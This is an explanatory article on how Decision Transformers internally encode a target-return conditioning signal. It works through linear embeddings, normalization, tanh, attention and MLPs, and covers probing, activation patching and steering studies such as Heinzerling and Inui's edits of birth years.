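# How transformers internally encode a continuous conditioning signal such as reward

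## How a transformer is told what reward to aim for

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items and predicts what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on transformers. Some transformers also take a number as an instruction. For example, if a user enters 50 before a simple video game begins, a transformer trained to play it this way should aim for a score of about 50. If the user enters 90 instead, the model should play better and finish near 90, using the same weights.

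A number that sets the reward a transformer should aim for is a conditioning signal, an extra input that specifies what kind of output the model should produce. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) suggest that a game studio could use one to match computer opponents to beginners and experts, or an animator could use one to get both walking and running from a single model, without retraining a network for each level. The number passes through several layers of arithmetic before the model chooses a move, and the form it takes in those layers is an open question.

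### A target that shrinks as rewards come in

These models come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program receives a numerical reward after each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole episode, such as one game, and the target return is the total that the user asks for. A fixed target would go stale as the game proceeds, since a model that has already scored 80 out of 90 should play for only 10 more. So at each step the model receives the return-to-go, the reward still to be collected from that step to the end. In the notation of Tanaka and colleagues, the return-to-go at step $t$ is

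$$\hat{R}_t = R^{\text{target}} - \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} r_{t'}$$

where $r_{t'}$ is the reward from an earlier step. Here is a game of three moves with a target of 90:

| Step | Return-to-go at the input | Reward from the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 25 |

After the third move, 15 points remain, so the model fell 15 points short of the target. A final balance of zero would mean that the model hit the target exactly, and a negative balance would mean that it scored more than the user wanted.

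The model learns from recorded games. A script labels each step with its return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the game. A game with rewards of 20, 0 and 30 gets the labels 50, 30 and 30, and the model learns to predict the recorded move at each step from the label and the situation. The label describes rewards that were earned in the recorded game, and the number becomes a target only when someone uses the trained model and chooses it. The training loss compares predicted moves with recorded ones and does not measure whether a model given a target of 90 goes on to earn 90.

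Many users never set an intermediate target. According to Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, they usually set the initial target above the highest possible return to request the best play available. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, set a stricter standard. They hold that one network should contain a family of policies (rules for choosing actions) indexed by the target, and that a higher target should consistently lead to a higher expected return. A model that plays superbly at the top setting can still fail this standard by playing identically at 50 and at 70.

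### The Decision Transformer

The standard design for feeding a return to a transformer is the Decision Transformer, which appeared in 2021. It lays an episode out as one long sequence in which three kinds of item alternate:

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_t, s_t$$

Here $s$ is a state, which describes the situation (for example, the game screen or a robot's joint angles), and $a$ is an action. Each item is a token, one position in the sequence with its own vector of numbers. A return is a single number while a state may contain hundreds, so the model has a separate linear layer for each kind of item, and all three layers produce vectors of the same length. The layer for returns multiplies the return by one learned vector and adds another.

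A GPT-style network then processes the sequence, with each token attending only to itself and earlier tokens. The model predicts the action from the final-layer vector at the latest state token. This is the last token available when the model chooses an action, and it comes right after the return token.

The return enters at one position, and the action is predicted at another. *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom, 2023), which analyzes a very small Decision Transformer trained on a grid-world game, points out that the return can therefore affect the action only if the network moves information from the return token to the state token. How that happens depends on three parts of the transformer.

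The residual stream is a running vector that the network keeps at every token position. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever a layer writes there persists until a later layer removes it.

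Only attention layers move information between tokens, while the feed-forward blocks, or MLPs, process each position separately. At the state token, an attention layer computes a weight for every token it can attend to, multiplies a vector from each of those tokens by its weight, and adds the sum to the state token's residual stream. Without attention, changing the requested return from 50 to 90 could not affect the action.

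The attention weights are never negative and always sum to one, so more weight on the state and action tokens leaves less for the return token. The weights also vary with the situation. In Bloom's grid world, one attention component at the state token placed less weight on the return token whenever the square ahead was not empty. Because the network computes the weights partly from the return token's own vector, changing the return can change both the weight on that token and the information it passes on.

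The remaining part, layer normalization, acts before a layer reads from the residual stream. It usually subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues leave it out of their equations because they can fold everything except an input-dependent scaling factor into the neighbouring weights. That simplification is reasonable for most purposes but less so here, because the conditioning signal is a quantity and the model needs to know its size. Bloom removed layer normalization from the grid-world model to make the arithmetic easier to follow, so that model is simpler than a standard Decision Transformer in a way that could matter.

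A Decision Transformer works on a window of recent steps, each with its own return-to-go. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that two successive returns differ only by a reward the model has already received. In the table above, the sequence 90, 60, 40 holds the same information as the number 40 together with the past rewards 30 and 20. Past rewards don't indicate how much more reward the user wants. If the states and actions fully describe the situation, only the latest return should matter, although the paper allows for tasks in which a reward provides information missing from the observations.

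For this reason they removed the returns from the sequence. Their model processes only states and actions, and a single linear layer turns the latest return into a scale and a shift, which the model applies to its last internal vector before predicting the action. Scores rose on all nine robot-control datasets they tried, by 0.5 to 31.1 points. Merely hiding the older return tokens from a standard Decision Transformer changed little. *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, from the same group, also tests mixing the return into each state before the transformer runs. The return can therefore reach the output by quite different routes, and the route affects performance. However, these scores measure only how well the model performs, so they don't show whether a middling target produces a middling result.

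### Probes, patching and steering

Researchers have three main ways to find out what a network does with a number like this.

A probe is a small model, often linear, trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations (the vectors inside it as it runs). To build one for reward, a researcher would run the transformer with many different returns, save the vector at the state token each time, and fit a regression from vector to return. If the regression also predicts the return on new examples, the vector contains information about it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping probes simple, since a powerful probe may compute the quantity itself from other information in the activations. They also warn that finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it.

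Activation patching directly tests whether the model uses information about the target reward. The researcher runs the model with a target of 90 and saves an internal vector, then runs it again with a target of 50 and swaps in the saved vector at the same place. If the model now picks the move it would have picked at 90, the vector carries information about the target that affects the model's choice. If the move doesn't change, the result is less clear, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

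That problem is likely to be common with return tokens. A window of 20 steps contains 20 of them, so patching one leaves the other 19 in place. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish* (2026) analyses the general problem mathematically. For one idealised type of connection, patching one site at a time misses 30.0% of the dimensions of a space of possible interactions when two sites are involved, and 71.4% when there are five. Patching several sites at once recovers much of what single patches miss.

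To steer a model, researchers use the same access to add a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, then observe how its behaviour changes. The vector is usually the difference between activations recorded under two contrasting conditions, a method that *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes. For reward, a researcher could subtract the average activation at a target of 50 from the average at 90, then add half the difference to a run at 50 to see whether the model plays as if the target were 70.

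### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Saying that a network "represents" the reward can mean at least four different things, and one can be true without the next being true.

Can the reward be read from the activations? This is what a probe tests, and it is the weakest of the four.

A probe can identify reward targets perfectly even if the network doesn't store them in order. Suppose a network stores the targets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 as five points scattered at random through its activation space. A probe that sorts activations into five classes could be right every time, even though the point for 60 need not lie between those for 50 and 70. To establish order, a researcher has to look at the geometry of the activations, which might move steadily in one direction as the reward rises or follow a curve on which neighbouring values stay neighbours.

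A model trained only on games scoring 50 and 90 can still be given a target of 70. If it then plays for a score in between, its response is interpolable. If it plays exactly as it does at 50 or at 90, or plays badly, its response is lookup-like, meaning the network has stored separate answers with nothing useful between them. The response can be lookup-like even when the activations line up in order from 50 to 90, because a later layer could apply a cut-off at 65, so that 70 produces the same play as 90.

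*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows how much the information that can be read from a transformer's activations can differ from the information its output depends on. The evidence applies to reward only by analogy, because the network counts shapes in pictures. Huang and Chang trained an image transformer to report how many black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10, a picture contained, then applied linear probes and patching to every layer. The model produces its answer at a single summary token, so the count has to move there from the tokens that cover the shapes, much as a return has to move to the state token.

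In the final layers, probes read the count from the shape tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, copying one shape's vector from a picture of two shapes into a picture of one shape changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count only weakly there. The count became readable from the summary token in the middle layers, but that token influenced the answer only in the last layers. The experiment used one network and 20 pairs of pictures, so the particular layers mean little, but it shows that tokens with a readable count can have no effect on the answer and that tokens with a weakly readable one can still change it.

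Another analogy comes from language models. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Deleting the internal features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs, while deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%.

The answers may also differ between parts of the same network. At the return token, before the first layer, the return can be read directly and its values are kept in order. Ten layers later, at the state token from which the model predicts the action, all four questions are still open.

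There are four views of how a transformer encodes a target reward, based on studies of reward inputs and on language-model studies where numbers, lengths, ages and weekdays stand in for reward. The first is that the reward becomes a position along a single direction in activation space, so a higher target moves the vector further in that direction. The second is that it becomes a position on a curve, where nearby values stay close together. The third is that the network sorts rewards into a few separate states, each with its own behaviour and nothing meaningful in between. The fourth is that the number enters the network but has little effect on the model's decisions, so the model acts in much the same way whatever reward the user asks for.

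## What a linear reward embedding guarantees and what later layers can change

A linear layer with a single input turns the return into a vector. For a return $R$, it computes

$$e(R) = Rw + b$$

where $w$ and $b$ are vectors that the model learns in training, each as long as the residual stream is wide (128 numbers in the original Decision Transformers). This is the linear reward embedding. A good deal follows from the formula by algebra alone, whatever values training gives to $w$ and $b$.

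A return of 0 gives the vector $b$, and every extra unit of return adds one more copy of $w$. The embeddings of all possible returns therefore lie on one straight line, in order and at equal spacing. As long as $w$ isn't zero, simple arithmetic recovers the return exactly:

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (e(R) - b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$. A linear probe at this point is bound to succeed, so its success is no evidence about what the model has learned.

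For returns between 0 and 1, the same formula has a more intuitive form:

$$Rw + b = (1-R)\,b + R\,(w+b)$$

A linear embedding maps a return of 0 to the vector $b$, a return of 1 to $w+b$, and every return in between to a mixture of the two. A return of 0.7, for example, is 30% $b$ and 70% $w+b$. Even if 0.7 never occurred in training, it still gets its proper place on the line, because the two endpoints determine every other point. *CaptionSmiths* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2025) mixes two endpoint vectors in this way to control the length of image captions.

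A further linear operation, which multiplies by a matrix $M$ and adds a vector $c$, turns the line into $R(Mw) + (Mb + c)$. This is another straight line, or a single point if $Mw$ is zero. In a purely linear network, equal increases in the return would change the output by equal amounts. But transformers also apply nonlinear operations, and the first one acts on the return very early.

### The released Decision Transformer code

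Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) released code with *Decision Transformer* in two separate programs, one for robot control and one for Atari games, which treat the return differently.

The robot-control program divides the return by 1,000 (by 10 for a small robot-arm task) before applying the linear layer. It evaluates the one-legged Hopper robot at target returns of 3,600 and 1,800, so the layer receives 3.6 and 1.8. The program then adds a learned vector for the current timestep to the layer's output and applies layer normalization to the sum. PyTorch's *decision transformer*, a maintained version of the model, defines the same linear layer and normalization.

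The Atari program passes in the raw return, for example 90 for Breakout. After the linear layer, it applies tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, then adds vectors for position and timestep. Using tanh instead of layer normalization did not significantly change the scores. The grid-world model in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* uses neither tanh nor layer normalization.

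With $\tau_t$ for the timestep vector and $p_t$ for the position and timestep vectors of the Atari program, the vector that enters the transformer is

$$\text{LayerNorm}\!\left(\tfrac{R}{1000}w + b + \tau_t\right) \quad\text{or}\quad \tanh(Rw + b) + p_t$$

In neither program does a straight line reach the first transformer layer.

Dividing by 1,000 changes where training starts but not what the layer can express, since a model could get the same effect by learning a $w$ that is 1,000 times shorter.

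### Layer normalization bends the line into an arc

Suppose $w$ has length 1, $b$ has length 2, the two are at right angles, and the entries of each average zero, so that subtracting the average changes nothing. The embedding then has length $\sqrt{R^2+4}$. Normalization divides by a multiple of this length. If we scale the vector to length 1 for simplicity, its coordinate along $w$ is

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{R^2+4}}$$

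The table also gives the coordinate along $b$ and the coordinate along the direction halfway between the two.

| Return $R$ | Along $w$ | Along $b$ | Along the halfway direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.894 | 0.949 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 0.981 | 0.196 | 0.832 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.774 |

The coordinate along $w$ always rises with the return, but it saturates. Raising the return from 0 to 2 adds 0.707 to the coordinate, while raising it from 10 to 20 adds 0.014. The line has become an arc of a circle, with high returns crowded near one end. The learned scale and shift inside layer normalization stretch and move the circle. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) states more generally that the output of layer normalization always lies on an ellipsoid.

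The crowding begins when $Rw$ becomes about as long as $b$, which happens at a return of 2 in this example. With these vectors, the Hopper targets have well-separated components of 0.874 and 0.669 along $w$. Without the division by 1,000, they would differ only in the seventh decimal place until training shortened $w$.

No information is lost in exact arithmetic, because the coordinate along $w$ divided by the coordinate along $b$ is $R/2$ at every return. But a later layer that takes a weighted sum of coordinates can't compute this ratio, and a layer that uses only the coordinate along $w$ has to distinguish 0.981 from 0.995 to separate a return of 10 from a return of 20.

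The halfway column is more surprising because the projection of the normalized vector onto that direction peaks at a return of 2 and is smaller on both sides. So normalization followed by a linear projection can produce a non-monotone response without attention or an MLP.

Without the offset $b$, $Rw$ would point the same way for every positive return, so normalization would erase the return's size and leave only its sign. In the robot-control program, the timestep vector is part of this offset, so the arc can differ from step to step. For example, after normalization, a return of 5 at a timestep where the offset has length 4 would have the same coordinate along $w$ as a return of 2.5 at a timestep where the offset has length 2.

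The same effect appears in xVal (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023), a method for putting numbers into language models that was designed for scientific data. It gives every number the same token, multiplies that token's learned vector by the number's value, and adds a position vector, which takes the place of $b$. If the number and position vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, Golkar and colleagues show that the coordinate along the number vector after normalization is $x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$. In trained models they found approximately this curve, and it was nearly identical at every position. Because the curve flattens for large values, they rescaled all numbers to lie between −5 and 5. These numbers were temperatures and planetary orbits, so the evidence is by analogy, but the arithmetic is the same for a return.

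The effect of the saturation depends on the range of values in use. In the temperature task, removing the normalization before the first MLP left the validation loss at 0.0068. Golkar and colleagues explain that the numbers were small enough to stay on the nearly straight part of the curve.

xVal normalizes a copy of the vector inside each block and leaves the unnormalized number in the residual stream, so a later layer could in principle recover it. The robot-control Decision Transformer instead normalizes the embedding before it enters the residual stream, so later layers receive only the nonlinearly distorted version.

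Layers further down normalize again. Stollenwerk (2025), in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*, gives the general form for RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the average. A coordinate $x$ becomes proportional to

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{r^2 + x^2}}$$

where $r$ is the length of the rest of the vector. The example above has $r = 2$. In a residual stream $r$ also includes whatever other layers have written, so the same return can be in the steep part of the curve in one situation and in the flat part in another.

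*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) plots inputs against outputs for normalization layers in three trained models. Early layers were close to linear, and deeper ones often traced an S shape much like tanh. The plots show that normalization layers in trained networks receive inputs extreme enough for the squashing to matter. However, they pool many tokens, and each token has its own straight line with a slope that depends on the spread of its values, so they don't directly show how one token responds to a changing return.

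### Tanh can leave few coordinates that respond

In the Atari program, tanh acts on each of the 128 coordinates separately. It is nearly flat for inputs above 2 or below −2 (tanh 2 is 0.964), so a coordinate whose input is in either range barely responds to a change in return.

The code leaves the return layer at PyTorch's default initialization, which for a layer with one input draws values uniformly between −1 and 1. At a return $R$ of 3 or more, an average of $256/R$ of the 128 coordinates therefore have inputs between −2 and 2, where they still respond, before training. That is about 13 coordinates for the Pong target of 20, about 3 for the Breakout target of 90, and usually none for a Seaquest target of 1,150.

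After tanh, each coordinate still moves in only one direction as the return rises, so exact arithmetic would preserve the order of returns. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9, so two large returns can have identical values in almost every coordinate. Training can undo much of this rounding by shrinking the weights, and the code applies a penalty that pushes them towards zero. Finding out how much they shrank would require inspecting the trained weights.

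Tian and Chen (2025), in *Unified token representations for sequential decision models*, use a similar design, a linear layer followed by a sigmoid (the same S shape, running from 0 to 1). They argue that weights of different sizes protect the signal, because coordinates with small weights stay sensitive at large returns. With a weight of 0.01, returns of 100 and 200 give 0.731 and 0.881, but with a weight of 1, both give 1 to many decimal places. This protection covers only the coordinates whose weights are small enough for the returns in use, so Tian and Chen's conclusion that no component of the return signal saturates completely is too strong.

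### Attention can turn the line into a switch or a hump

Attention, which carries the return to the state token, can reshape it on the way. Leave normalization aside for a moment. A first-layer attention component at the state token gives the return token a score that is linear in the return, $s(R) = \alpha R + \beta$. The softmax function then converts the scores of all visible tokens into the attention weights. If there is one competing token and its score is 0, the return token's weight is a sigmoid of $s$:

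$$\sigma(s) = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

At the first step of an episode, the state token can attend only to the return token and itself, so the return token competes with just one other token for attention.

A gentle slope gives a gradual response. With $s = 4R - 2$, the weight is 0.40 at a return of 0.4 and 0.60 at a return of 0.6. With a slope ten times as steep, $s = 40R - 20$, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98. The attention component now works as a switch, even though the embeddings are still evenly spaced on their line. Most returns below 0.4 have nearly the same effect as one another, and so do most returns above 0.6.

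The return also changes the information that this weight multiplies. For example, a component's score might fall with the return, as in $s = 2 - 4R$, while the information it passes on is $R$ itself.

| Return $R$ | Attention weight | Contribution (weight × $R$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.731 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.269 | 0.202 |
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The return token's contribution peaks at a target of 0.5 and then declines. Raising the target from 0.5 to 1 would cut the contribution by more than half. Both quantities that produce it are linear in the return, and the embedding does not prevent them from combining this way. Other attention components may compensate.

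The switching point can also move as an episode goes on. In a robot-control model with a window of 20 steps, the latest return token eventually shares attention with 58 other tokens. If all of them scored 0, the return token would need a score of $\ln 58$, about 4.1, to get half the weight. For the steep switch above, that would move the threshold from a return of 0.50 to 0.60. In practice the other tokens' scores vary, so the threshold could move up or down.

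In later layers, the state token contains some information about the return, so the return affects both the query and the key. The attention score can then include a term in $R^2$, so an attention head can attend strongly to middling returns and weakly to both low and high ones.

### MLPs can cut the line into pieces

The MLPs in the robot-control models have 512 internal units each. A unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero. Along the line of embeddings, ignoring normalization again, its output is

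$$\max(0,\ \alpha R + \gamma)$$

which is flat on one side of some return and sloped on the other. Two such units are enough for a step:

$$5\max(0, R-0.4) - 5\max(0, R-0.6)$$

Two ReLU units can make a function that is 0 for returns below 0.4, 1 for returns above 0.6, and a linear ramp in between. Three units can make a narrow tent that is zero except between 0.4 and 0.6. With a tent around each return in the training data, an MLP could respond to each one separately, like a lookup table, even though the embedding is linear. Whether training produces such functions is an empirical question.

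### Other ways to feed in a number

Designers have several alternatives to the linear layer, and each one fixes something different about values that lie between the trained ones.

| Method | How the number enters | Form at an intermediate value |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | $Rw + b$ | A point between its neighbours on a line |
| Table of learned vectors | One vector for each value or range | None, or the same vector as the rest of its range |
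| Piecewise linear code | Learned points joined by straight segments | A point on a segment |
| Sinusoidal code | Waves of several frequencies, then a linear layer | A point on a smooth curve |
| Multiplied number vector (xVal) | $Ru$ plus a position vector | A point between its neighbours on a line |
| Scaling and shifting | The number sets a multiplier and an offset for internal vectors | An intermediate multiplier and offset, if both are linear in the number |
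| Interpolated weights | The number mixes two sets of network weights | An intermediate set of weights |

In a table of learned vectors, nothing ties the vector for 60 to the vectors for 50 and 70, so the model has to learn any relation between them from data. *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (2022) describes the table and the linear layer as opposite ends of a trade-off between using few parameters and being able to express many functions. It proposes a compromise that splits the range into bins and records the fraction of each bin that lies below the number. With four equal bins between 0 and 100, a return of 60 becomes (1, 1, 0.4, 0). A linear layer turns this encoding into a path that can change direction at every bin edge. *Improving Deep Tabular Learning* (2025) uses a similar method, with a learned vector for each bin and linear interpolation inside it.

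Sinusoidal codes are common for positions and times. Xu, Peshin and colleagues (2026), in *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys*, use one to give product prices to a language model that recommends products:

$$\gamma(p) = [\sin(2\pi b_1 p), \cos(2\pi b_1 p), \ldots, \sin(2\pi b_K p), \cos(2\pi b_K p)]$$

where $b_1, \ldots, b_K$ are frequencies. Their reason is that a direct linear projection may be sensitive to scale and may miss fine differences. A wave with frequency 10 separates 0.50 from 0.51 by a tenth of a full turn, whereas on a straight line they are only 1% of the range apart. The cost is that each wave repeats, so values 0.1 apart look identical to that wave, and only the combination of frequencies keeps them distinct. Adding prices raised the share of cases in which the right product was among the top five from 4.15% to 4.63% for beauty products but lowered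 it from 6.00% to 5.57% for toys. These comparisons are between models with and without prices, so they don't show that waves are better than a linear layer.

Scaling and shifting, which Tanaka and colleagues build into their Return-Aligned Decision Transformer, has a different geometry. If the multiplier and offset are linear in the return, an internal vector $h$ becomes

$$(Ra_1 + a_0) \odot h + Rc_1 + c_0$$

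where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Raising the return by one moves the vector by $a_1 \odot h + c_1$, which depends on $h$ and so on the situation. A linear embedding moves by the same $w$ in every situation. A researcher looking for a single "reward direction" in such a model might therefore find a different one in each state, even though the response to the return is perfectly linear in each.

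Interpolating weights takes the endpoint idea furthest. Park, McCann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Parameter Interpolation for Scalar Conditioning*, keep two complete sets of weights, $\theta^0$ and $\theta^1$, and run the network with the mixture

$$[1-\lambda(s)]\,\theta^0 + \lambda(s)\,\theta^1$$

where $s$ is the number and $\lambda$ is a learned function that rises from 0 to 1. The function can't go down, because the method builds it by adding up positive steps. Even so, the behaviour of the mixed network need not lie between the behaviours at the ends. Imagine two layers that each multiply by a single weight, and let both weights be 1 in the first set and −1 in the second. At either end the network returns its input unchanged, since $1 \times 1$ and $(-1) \times (-1)$ are both 1. Halfway, both weights are 0 and the output is always 0.

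Park and colleagues tested the method on image generators, where the number is the amount of noise in a picture. In a network called ADM, the average error in predicting the noise was slightly lower with interpolated weights (0.01772) than with scaling and shifting (0.01794). How they expressed the number had a larger effect. They compared the noise level itself, which ran from 0.01 to 157, with the step number, which ran from 0 to 999 and carries the same information in the same order. At the highest noise level, the error was about five times larger with the raw noise level than with the step number, in both networks they tried. By analogy, the units in which a designer expresses a return could matter as much as the type of embedding.

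The clearest comparison between graded and table-like inputs comes from xVal, for which Golkar and colleagues trained models to look up a number in a short list. A model with a separate token for each of 28,800 numerical values returned the number correctly to three significant figures 99.9% of the time, compared with 6% for the xVal model. But xVal had the lower average squared error, 0.003 against 0.007, because its mistakes were small while the other model's rare mistakes were large.

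In another task, the models had to infer the time interval used in a simulation of planetary orbits. The training data contained only a few intervals, and the test included others. Models using three of the four text-based encodings never predicted an interval that was missing from training. xVal predicted values in between, with a squared error of 0.00125 against 0.0047 for the best alternative. But the input encoding may not explain the whole difference. xVal also outputs numbers through a dedicated unit trained on squared error, while the text-based models choose among tokens and are trained with a loss that does not depend on how close a wrong number is to the right one.

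A network can learn an ordered representation from a table of separate vectors. Golkar and colleagues plotted the learned vectors for three-digit tokens and found that models trained on arithmetic had arranged them along a fairly precise curve, while models trained on planetary data had arranged them more loosely. A network can also learn separate responses to values embedded along a straight line.

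The linear embedding $Rw + b$ is continuous in the return $R$, and later layers preserve that continuity. Linear maps, softmax, tanh and the usual MLP functions are all continuous, as is layer normalization with the small constant that software adds to prevent division by zero. A small enough change in the return therefore changes the final vector only slightly, which a table of vectors does not guarantee. But the response can still be arbitrarily steep, fall as the return rises, or stay flat throughout. The linear embedding is therefore compatible with all four views of what the return becomes deeper in the network.

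## The view that reward becomes a position along one direction

At the input of a Decision Transformer, asking for more reward amounts to steering, since raising the return by $g$ adds $g$ copies of the learned vector $w$ to the embedding. The first view is that something like this remains true deeper in the network. It can't hold exactly, because layer normalization or tanh bends the line almost at once. But training could still produce a vector at the state token of roughly this form:

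$$h(R, s) \approx h_0(s) + f(R)\,u$$

Here $h_0(s)$ depends only on the situation $s$, $u$ is one fixed direction, and $f$ rises with the return. The representation is linear if $f$ is a straight line and only monotone if $f$ rises unevenly. Either way, the vector for a target of 70 lies between the vectors for 50 and 90, and a later layer can find its position along $u$ with a single weighted sum.

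Most of the evidence for this view is by analogy with language models, where researchers have looked for directions that track years, sums and lengths. The direct evidence comes from Decision Transformers and is about their behaviour, not their activations.

### The linear representation hypothesis

This view is a specific case of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1976 cognitive science paper. There it meant that people store numbers along an imaginary number line, which is very close to the claim that transformers encode reward as a position along one direction.

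Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual wording mixes two claims. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The other, which Olah considers deeper, is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the network combines features by adding their vectors and represents a more intense feature with a longer vector in the same direction. For reward, addition means that the term $f(R)\,u$ does not depend on the situation, and scaling means that a higher target lengthens this term without changing its direction.

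The linear representation hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, all features are directions, but researchers have found counterexamples, such as days of the week. In the weak version, some features are directions, which hardly any experiment could refute. Neither version settles how a model represents reward. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. A monotone representation of reward, which keeps values in order but may space them unevenly, is as good as a linear one only if uneven spacing doesn't count as a difference.

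Lee and colleagues propose that any such claim should name the model, the place in the network, the feature and the data, and should state whether the network only forms the representation or also uses it. One of their examples shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear probes on a transformer trained on Othello distinguished black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the probes instead classified pieces as the current player's or the opponent's, accuracy rose to 99%. By analogy, a probe for the raw return might do badly in a Decision Transformer that had converted the return into something more useful for choosing a move, such as the reward needed per remaining step.

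### Reading birth years from activations

The most careful study of graded quantities along a direction is by Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They give a formal definition. Let $x_h$, $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the activations for three items whose quantities are in the order $q_h > q_i > q_j$. The representation is monotone if there is one direction $u$ such that, for every such triple,

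$$x_h - x_j = \alpha_{hj}\,u, \qquad x_i - x_j = \alpha_{ij}\,u, \qquad \alpha_{hj} > \alpha_{ij} > 0$$

On this view, raising the reward target from 50 to 90 moves the activation in the same direction as raising it from 50 to 70, and moves it farther, though not necessarily twice as far.

Real activations can't meet the literal definition, which requires all the items to lie on one straight line, because the vectors for two people differ in much more than their birth years. Heinzerling and Inui therefore test two consequences of the definition. They check whether a few directions are enough to predict the quantity, and whether pushing an activation along one of those directions changes the model's answer monotonically.

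The researchers chose six numeric properties and sampled 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They asked a language model questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and saved the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then used partial least squares regression to predict the model's own answer from that activation. This method finds directions along which the activations vary with the answer, starting with the best one, and predicts the answer from the activation's positions along them. The more familiar principal component analysis finds the directions with the most variation, whether or not that variation is related to the answer.

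The results below are for Llama 2 13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the answers that the regression explains, so it is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

| Property | Best $R^2$ | Directions used |
|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 |
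| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 |

The regressions predicted elevation least accurately in all four models tested, with an $R^2$ between 0.23 and 0.43. Regressions on shuffled answers failed, so the good scores don't come from the method's flexibility.

Using seven directions is consistent with the one-direction view, because the regression multiplies the position along each direction by a coefficient and adds the results. This gives a single weighted sum of the activation, so one combined direction is enough to read the year. The need for seven does show that the activations don't simply move along the first direction the method finds, which alone explains only about half of the variation in birth years. A good linear reading also doesn't establish that the points lie on a straight line, because one coordinate also rises steadily along the arc that layer normalization produces.

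### Editing Karl Popper's birth year

A regression shows only that the year can be read from the activations. To test whether this information affects the model's answer, Heinzerling and Inui added multiples of each direction to the activations for 100 people or places held out from the fitting. They used 80 edit strengths, covering the range of positions in the training data. They edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens at once because later layers can partly undo an edit to fewer layers or tokens.

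Karl Popper was born in 1902, and the unedited model gives that year. These are some of its answers after edits along the first and fifth directions, with the strongest edit scaled to 1:

| Edit strength | First direction | Fifth direction |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1880 |
| −0.7 | 1619 | 1880 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 |
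| 0.5 | 1932 | 1964 |
| 0.7 | 1941 | 1968 |
| 0.8 | 1941 | 2012 |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 |

The broad trend is as the one-direction view predicts. Pushing one way makes the model give Popper a later birth year, and pushing the other way makes it give an earlier one, even though the directions were computed from its activations for other people. But along the first direction, the answer falls to 1619, stays there, and then jumps forward to 1888 when the edit pushes further toward earlier years. Along the fifth direction, the answer never moves the wrong way, but it stays constant over long ranges of edit strength and then jumps 44 years between 0.7 and 0.8.

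Heinzerling and Inui summarise each series with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the edits with the order of the answers. It is 0.91 for the first direction and 0.98 for the fifth. These numbers look like evidence of a smooth dial, but the measure ignores the size of the steps. Suppose the answers form $k$ plateaus of equal length, in the right order. With many edit strengths, the rank correlation is then about

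$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{k^2}}$$

That gives 0.87 for two plateaus, 0.94 for three and 0.97 for four. An on-off switch, which has two plateaus, would therefore score higher than the 0.84 average for birth years across the 100 test cases.

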